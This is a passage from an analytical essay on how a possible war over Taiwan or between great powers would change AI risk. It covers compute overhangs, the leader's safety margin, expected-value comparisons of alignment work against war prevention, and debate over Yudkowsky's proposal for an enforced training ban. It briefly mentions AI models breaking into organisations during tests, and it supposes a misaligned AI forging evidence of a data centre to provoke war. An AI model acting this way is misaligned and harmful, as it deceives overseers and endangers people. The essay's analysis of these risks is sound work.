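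Lifland has estimated how much of a pause would be lost in this way. In his group's model, postponing the first stage of training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the company's other research continues. This is only a modeled figure, and he thinks it is slightly too low, but it suggests that pausing one part of development may achieve very little.

The main evidence against a large overhang after a war is that chip factories take a long time to build. In the earlier example of a war that stops Taiwan's output, the stock grows by at most about two-thirds in any of the first four years, even though other factories double their production every year. This is much slower than the threefold growth assumed for peacetime, so there is no sudden jump. A jump is more likely after a blockade that leaves Taiwan's factories intact, especially if finished chips have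 piled up in warehouses.

A deliberate pause could cause a larger overhang than a war. If developers stopped training new models for two years while chip production kept growing at the same rate, the stock of chips would be nine times larger when they started again. To prevent this, governments would have to limit chips as well as training. A war that destroyed chip factories would limit the supply without government action, but it would also cause terrible harm.

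### The leader's margin

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can stop for nearly six months to test its models and make them safer, and still finish first. According to WPXI, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead over China is larger, especially if China had to advance the technology itself instead of following others. Lifland considers the lead far too short for the years of work he thinks necessary, and therefore wants an international agreement, which war would make much harder to reach.

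A war could also erase the margin by cutting off the leader's chips. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the amateur simulation discussed earlier, models this within the *AI 2027* scenario. It puts the arrival of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, between one and seven months after highly capable AI first appears. A leader with a shorter margin than that could not wait for the safety case without being overtaken. The main assumptions are:

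- In May 2025 the leading American company has about nine times as much computing power as its Chinese rival.
- Without a war, the American company's computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year and the Chinese company's fivefold, so they would be equal in January 2031.
- In May 2026 China merges its AI companies, which multiplies its leader's computing power by 2.5.
- An invasion sharply slows the growth of the American company's computing power. The US government may respond by giving it its rivals' chips, which also multiplies its computing power by 2.5.

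The simulation also has a version, besides the proportional one described earlier, in which progress grows with the square root of computing power, so a company with four times as many chips advances only twice as fast.

| Version | Invasion in March 2026 | Invasion in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, and China steals an advanced American model in January 2027 | The US leads by 3 months | The US leads by 8 months |
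| Proportional, and the US pools its chips | China draws level 37 months after May 2025 | China draws level 41 months after May 2025 |

A three-month lead would probably be too short to wait for the safety case. In the square-root version, the American company would keep its lead despite the invasion if there were no theft. The simulation's author concludes that the chance to slow down could easily be lost, for example through economic trouble in the United States.

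Both invasion dates have passed without an invasion, so the results only illustrate how a margin could disappear. They also depend on the code's doubtful assumption that an invasion would slow only the American company, even though the post states that it would force both countries to rely on their own chips. On the post's figures, the American company would have about twice its rival's computing power just before a November invasion, and it would keep that ratio if the war stopped both from adding more.

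Pooling could restore some of the American lead. In the proportional version with a November invasion and no theft, a pooled American project would reach highly capable AI in about 25 months under the formula, and the Chinese company would in about 33. That would give the United States about eight months to work on safety. But the American project would also reach highly capable AI five months sooner than in the original scenario, so alignment researchers would have less time unless the government used its lead for safety work.

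### The cost of waiting

Even if people use a delay well, other dangers continue in the meantime. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, such as living with nuclear weapons, and grows with the time spent in it. A transition risk comes from making a particular change, and depends more on how people make the change than on how long they take. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk.

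Delay lowers the total risk as long as each extra year reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in state risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent and each year of good alignment work cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. The first year removes 1 percentage point. If other existential dangers add 0.1 points a year, delay keeps lowering the total risk for about 22 years, after which each year of research removes less than 0.1 points.

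During a war, researchers might reduce the AI risk by only a hundredth each year. The first year would then remove 0.1 points, just enough to offset the risk from other dangers that year. If the war also made those dangers worse, for example by starting a new nuclear arms race, the delay would raise the total risk from the first year.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a conclusion more favourable to speed. They modelled a society whose technology makes it richer but can also endanger it, and found two reasons why faster progress may lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also becomes richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, because extra goods matter less to them and they have a better future to lose. If governments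 act on that willingness, the yearly risk rises and then falls.

For example, if crossing a dangerous stage takes 20 years at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 4 per cent. Doubling the speed cuts this to about 2 per cent. But if hurrying adds a transition risk of 3 per cent, the faster route is worse. The argument therefore favours speed when danger comes mainly from the time spent at each stage and governments respond sensibly. It favours delay when haste causes accidents, or when governments neglect safety however rich their countries are.

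A delay caused by war keeps people in the dangerous stage for longer. It also makes them poorer, so they would probably spend less on safety.

Waiting would harm people alive today in another way. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is even partly right, many people would die during a long delay who could have been saved. This matters most to someone who cares mainly about the present generation.

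### AI as a way out of the nuclear age

Some people argue that nuclear danger is a reason to build advanced AI quickly, because as long as rival states have nuclear weapons, an accident or a political crisis will eventually start a war. Trade and democracy once seemed to be reducing the danger, but China and Russia have since become more autocratic. Advanced AI might offer a way out by proposing fairer settlements, helping to govern without favouring any group, or improving missile defences. On this view, a war that delayed AI would prolong the nuclear danger.

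The argument depends on the size of the yearly danger. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, an extra decade adds about a 5 per cent chance of one. Under the invented recovery figures given earlier, people would never recover from about 11 per cent of such wars, so the decade adds about 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. In the example above, ten years of good alignment work would cut AI risk from 10 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, a reduction of about 6.5 percentage points.

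On these numbers, delay is clearly better for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival. The choice is closer for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because even a nuclear war that humanity recovered from could kill billions of them. Moving faster is better if the yearly danger of nuclear war is much higher than assumed, nothing else is likely to reduce it, and extra time would do little for alignment.

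But AI would end the nuclear danger only if it did what people intended, so anyone who wants AI as protection against nuclear war still needs alignment to succeed. Ending the danger also depends on nobody starting a war to prevent a rival from building AI, and better missile defences could frighten a rival into attacking before the defences were ready. If a war has already happened, the case for hurrying is weaker in that frightened governments would be more likely to build AI as a weapon than as a way to make peace. But the survivors might still have thousands of warheads and would have just learned that deterrence can fail, which is a reason to hurry.

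## How to weigh the chance of war against AI risk

Someone choosing between alignment and other work needs to calculate separately how the chance of war affects the value of alignment work and how it affects its urgency, because a possible war can make the work less valuable without making it less urgent.

### How much a possible war lowers the value of alignment work

Let p be the chance of a derailing war, one that starts before transformative AI and delays or prevents it. Let r be the fraction of its value that alignment work keeps if such a war happens. The possibility of war then multiplies the value of the work by (1 − p) + pr, or 1 − p(1 − r). The value of r can account for wars that destroy research or make AI more dangerous, whereas the earlier formula, 1 − pq, covered only wars that permanently prevent AI.

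| Chance of a derailing war (p) | Fraction of value kept (r) | Value of alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 8% | 0 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.15 |

The 30 per cent is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for 2043. The 8 per cent is the chance of a great-power war before AI arrives if the median wait for AI is three years, so it includes some wars that would hardly delay AI. An r of 0 means the work is worthless after a war, which is too pessimistic if survivors would probably build AI again. The 0.85 comes from the invented recovery figures given earlier. In the last row, worse conditions after the war make alignment 50 per cent more valuable, so the chance of war is a reason to do more alignment work.

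The chance of war rarely changes which of two causes is better unless they were already close in value. Suppose an hour of alignment work would be worth ten times as much as an hour of someone's next best option if there were no chance of war. Even if the work became worthless after a war, the chance of war would have to exceed 90 per cent before the other option was better. That threshold would fall to 50 per cent if alignment work were worth twice as much as the other option, and to about 17 per cent if it were worth 20 per cent more. If alignment work kept half its value after a war, and was worth more than twice as much as the other option without one, it would remain better even if war were certain.

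These thresholds assume that the chance of war doesn't affect the value of the other option, but it does when that option is preventing war. If p rises from 10 to 30 per cent and r is 0, alignment work falls from 0.9 to 0.7 of its full value, while preventing the war becomes roughly three times as valuable because the danger has tripled. The comparison shifts almost fourfold towards preventing war, mostly because of the greater danger of war rather than the lower value of alignment work.

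### Whether to work now or after a war

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 3 years without a war, or 20 years after one. A researcher can do a piece of alignment work now or in year 5. Work done now helps in both cases, but only a share d of it survives a war. Work done in year 5 helps only if a war has delayed AI, because otherwise transformative AI will already have arrived.

Working now is therefore worth (1 − p) + pd, and working in year 5 is worth p. Working now is better unless p exceeds 1/(2 − d). That threshold is two thirds if half the work would survive a war, and one half if none would. With a three-year median wait for AI, the earlier estimates gave an 8 per cent chance that a great-power war comes first and an 18 per cent chance that an invasion of Taiwan does. Both are below one half, so someone who accepts them should not wait.

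The calculation treats the work as equally good whenever she does it, and as equally valuable in both futures. It also gives her only two dates to choose from. Changing these assumptions can change the answer:

- The researcher might do better work later, with more training or better models to study. If work in year 5 is worth g times as much, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + g − d). With g at 4 and d at 0.5, it falls to 22 per cent.
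- She might be unable to work after a war. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this, g is 0.5, and working now is better at any p below 100 per cent when half of it would survive.
- AI might take longer. If it would take ten years without a war, work done in year 5 would help in both cases. Waiting would then be better on these terms, because a war can't destroy work that nobody has done yet.
- She could also wait only until year 2, which would still be before AI arrived. A short delay for training may therefore be sensible even for someone who expects AI soon.

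The case for working now therefore depends more on short timelines than on a low chance of war. A researcher can also raise d by publishing her methods and training colleagues in several countries, and she then has less to lose by starting early.

### Concentrating on scenarios where work can matter

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people should give early dangers more attention than their probability alone would justify, because a year of work helps more when few other people will have time to contribute. Only people working now can deal with a danger that comes soon, while many others will have time to work on one that comes in fifty years.

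His model concerns problems whose difficulty nobody knows. The chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it, so the benefit of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to that total. A year's work on a problem that will receive 10 years of work therefore adds ten times as much to the chance of solving it as a year's work on a problem that will receive 100.

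Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now, using rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the problem of late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, even though most of the colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

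In a second model, he assumed that work attracts more work, so that enlarging the field by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent larger permanently. In this model, work aimed at late AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and he warned that different people's estimates could reverse the result. For instance, estimates of how much more work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

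He wrote when nearly everyone in the field expected AI to come late, so today's shorter timelines strengthen his conclusion. The same method works for war, with peace as the early scenario. Suppose that the chance of war, p, is 30 per cent, that AI takes 3 years in peace and 20 years after a war, and that a war halves the alignment field. The field would do the equivalent of 3 present-day years of work in peace and 10 after a war. Work aimed at the peaceful case would be worth (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (10 ÷ 3), or about eight times as much as work aimed at the war case. If the war left only a tenth of the field, the figure would be about 1.6. The argument is weaker for war because it assumes that more people will be available later, which may not be true after a war.

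Alignment researchers sometimes borrow the phrase "play to your outs" from card games. An out is a card that would turn a losing game into a win. A player who is behind should play as if that card is coming, since they lose without it. Someone who thinks nobody can align AI within three years might therefore plan as if a war will delay AI.

In a 2022 essay about facing likely failure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cautioned that one unlikely assumption may be reasonable, but people tend to add another each time their plan runs into trouble. For example, someone might assume that a war comes before AI (20 per cent likely), that it delays AI for long enough (50 per cent), that researchers can keep working (50 per cent) and that developers then use their results (50 per cent). The chance that all four hold is only 2.5 per cent, so the situation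 the plan is made for probably won't occur.

Cotton-Barratt favours working on the scenario in which AI arrives early, which is harder, because extra work does more good there. Someone who counts on a war, by contrast, has chosen a scenario mainly because it makes the problem easier. Cotton-Barratt also suggested keeping separate efforts for early and late AI. A field could sensibly have a few people preparing records for survivors of a war while most prepare for AI that arrives without one.

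### How the two dangers compare

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he gave them only as rough orders of magnitude.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, and had superforecasters and specialists in each danger exchange arguments and revise their forecasts over several months. The table gives their median forecasts for events before 2100. Extinction includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive, and a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

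| Forecast | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Extinction (superforecasters) | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction (specialists) | 3% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe (superforecasters) | 2.1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe (specialists) | 12% | 8% |

All three sources rate AI a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear war, by a factor of 100 for Ord and about 5 for both groups in the tournament. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures and cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably put nuclear war first.

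Later estimates do not settle the matter. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01 per cent over the next hundred years, a tenth of Ord's figure. The tournament's participants also expected much slower AI progress than has occurred. That is a reason to think their figures for AI are too low, though fast progress does not in itself make AI harder to align.

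Ord's estimates make AI about six times as dangerous as great-power war. The hundredfold gap between his estimates for AI and nuclear war is misleading here, because his 1 in 1,000 covers only nuclear war. He put the risk that great-power war adds, as a risk factor, at about 1.7 percentage points. That figure overlaps with his estimate for AI, because some of the AI risk comes from war.

Estimates of the extinction risk from war alone are even less certain. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of wars since 1816 implied that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. With 50 wars in the next hundred years, the total risk would be about 1.5 per cent. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare thinks this is too high, because an extinction-level war would have to be over a hundred times larger than the Second World War, and leaders would have strong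 reason to stop first. But the model counts only battle deaths, and many of its wars were fought with cannons and horses, so it may also miss some of the danger.

### Where one more person would help

How much good one more person could do about a danger depends on its size, its neglectedness (how few people already work on it), and its tractability (how much progress extra work would bring).

AI risk is much more neglected than war. 80,000 Hours assumes that about 250,000 US government employees work on issues related to great-power war, and that about 5 per cent of their effort goes to the most important parts. Adding the same share of 10,000 researchers in universities and think tanks gives the equivalent of about 13,000 people. Including other countries could double or triple this. 80,000 Hours once estimated that about 400 people were working on existential risks from AI.

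If the value of extra work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the number of people already working on a problem, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, one more person would make about 33 times as much difference to AI risk as to the risk of war, provided the two problems were equally large and difficult. This ratio depends on rough numbers. The estimate that 400 people work on AI risk is several years old, and if 4,000 do now, the ratio is only about 3.

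War also seems harder to influence. Scholars of international relations disagree even about when deterrence works, and a well-meant policy can do harm. For example, larger nuclear arsenals might make great-power war less likely but far worse if it happened. Clare's best guess is that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as lowering a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount.

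But easing tension could reduce five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. Dividing the tenfold difficulty by five leaves a roughly twofold disadvantage. Clare therefore advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times as effective at preventing war. He calls the calculation very rough. The tenfold difficulty may already include some of the effect of having 13,000 people in the field, so multiplying it by 33 would partly double-count that effect.

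Personal fit can easily make a threefold difference. A diplomat who speaks Mandarin and knows Chinese officials might do far more good by improving crisis communication than by retraining as a machine-learning researcher. A mathematician with no interest in politics should probably choose machine-learning research. 80,000 Hours also says people who understand both international relations and AI are badly needed, so someone with a foreign policy background may be able to work on both causes.

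### How preventing war affects AI risk

Preventing a war would also change the danger from AI, but people disagree about whether the danger would rise or fall. It would fall if the war would have led governments to build AI in haste, and rise if the war would have delayed AI and researchers would have used the extra time well.

The disagreement hardly matters for a full nuclear war, because on the earlier figures the chance that humanity never recovers far outweighs the fall in AI risk. It matters much more for a war over Taiwan. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent in peace, and that the war would either lower it to 9 per cent through delay or raise it to 12 per cent through racing. A diplomat who makes the war 1 percentage point less likely either raises AI risk by 0.01 points or lowers it by 0.02. Using Braumoeller's figure of 1 in 3,300 for the chance that a war causes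 extinction, the diplomat also lowers the direct risk of extinction by only 0.0003 points. For someone who counts only existential risk, the effect on AI risk is at least thirty times as large, and nobody is sure of its direction. Most people would also count the deaths of soldiers and civilians, which are a strong reason to prevent the war whether it would raise or lower AI risk.

How governments prevent war also matters. An arms build-up might deter an invasion but leave both governments afraid of falling behind in AI. An inspection agreement could reduce both the chance of war and the pressure to race. Someone unsure whether a wartime delay in AI development would help can therefore still favour measures that ease rivalry.

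### The claim that war is the lesser evil

Some people who expect AI to kill everyone think even nuclear war would be better. The best-known statement of this kind is Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME magazine. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces its main passages and a long discussion of them.

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, other countries should fear war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

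He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He said nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. He was sure that everyone would die without a halt.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop AI development. Yudkowsky's own article does not propose this. He later explained that the strike he had proposed would use conventional weapons, that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

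Yudkowsky restated his position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He now proposes a treaty under which countries would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He imagines North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building an unsupervised data centre. He thinks other countries should tell it to shut the data centre down, and destroy it with a conventional attack if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think other countries should call off the attack for fear that it would.

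He wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind tax law, which hardly anyone faces because people know they can avoid it by paying. Clear warnings matter because wars can start when one government misjudges what another will fight over. He also rejects attacks by individuals on AI companies or researchers, arguing that they would not work because other companies would buy the same chips and carry on.

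Other supporters of a ban take a similar view of enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement because some reckless countries might go ahead even if most understood the danger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) considers measures ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. He acknowledges that inspectors might struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

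Yudkowsky accepts some risk of war to enforce the ban, but this doesn't mean he wants a war. Members of a defensive alliance likewise accept some risk of war when they promise to defend each other, in the hope that nobody will attack. He expects the benefit to come from the ban, so his argument does not support hoping for a war because it would destroy chip factories. Without a ban, the survivors would be free to build AI again.

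### Objections to risking war

The most immediate objection is that a nuclear war would certainly kill huge numbers of people, while its benefit is uncertain. VICE pointed out that nuclear weapons are real and have killed people, whereas a machine that might destroy humanity was hypothetical. It called the AI systems of 2023 "stochastic parrots" with no minds of their own. That description is harder to defend now that AI models have broken into real organisations during tests, but those incidents don't show that superintelligence would kill everyone.

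In the forum discussion, one commenter accepted that the proposal made sense for someone over 99 per cent sure of doom, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20 per cent. The case for a strike depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody acts (a), the chance that the strike prevents it (b), and the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war (c). If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the war would kill half of humanity, the strike saves lives on average when ab is greater than c/2.

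| AI catastrophe (a) | Strike prevents it (b) | The strike saves lives if the chance of nuclear war (c) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |

So even someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent might support a strike on a country that has no nuclear weapons or powerful allies, but should oppose one on China or the United States unless it was very likely to work and very unlikely to escalate. Nobody has good estimates of b or c, which is a reason for caution.

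Survivors of a war would probably build AI again, which is a further problem, especially for the claim that war itself would be the lesser evil. On the earlier recovery figures, a full nuclear war carries an 11 per cent chance of permanent collapse and about an 85 per cent chance that survivors build transformative AI. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the war reduces total existential risk only when the chance of an AI catastrophe without it is above about 71 per cent. Even when that chance is 99 per cent, the war lowers the total only to about 95 per cent, and it kills billions of people. War would reduce the risk much more if survivors handled AI far more safely, but the evidence that they would is weak.

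Escalation is also hard to predict. VICE wrote that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's data centres "would start a war, full stop". A participant in the forum discussion replied that Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Another participant noted that nobody proposes bombing Russia, which does have them, over its conduct.

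A nuclear power that received such a threat might also think it was a bluff. Its leaders would worry that giving in would invite further demands, so they might hide their data centres and speed up their AI work, with less care for safety. If most governments feared AI enough to risk war, they would have gentler options, such as cutting off the country's supply of chips or spending far more on alignment. A misaligned AI could also provoke a war just by forging evidence of a secret data centre.

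Some critics think the proposal is morally wrong however the risks compare. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky accepts that attacking a country that hasn't signed one would be extraordinary. If a poor country trained a large model to find a cure for a disease, a strike could kill engineers who had broken no law their country had accepted. Supporters can reply that the country's neighbours haven't agreed to the risk of extinction either, but the strength of that reply depends on the evidence that the particular project endangers everyone.

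People can also misjudge their own forecasts. One contributor argued that someone whose estimate of doom is far above that of most experts should hesitate to take extreme action on it, even after taking the experts' disagreement into account. The same person thought it much less dangerous to recommend such action to governments, because officials would also hear from experts with views closer to the middle. An advantage of a treaty over one frightened government acting alone is that several governments would first have to agree that the danger was real.
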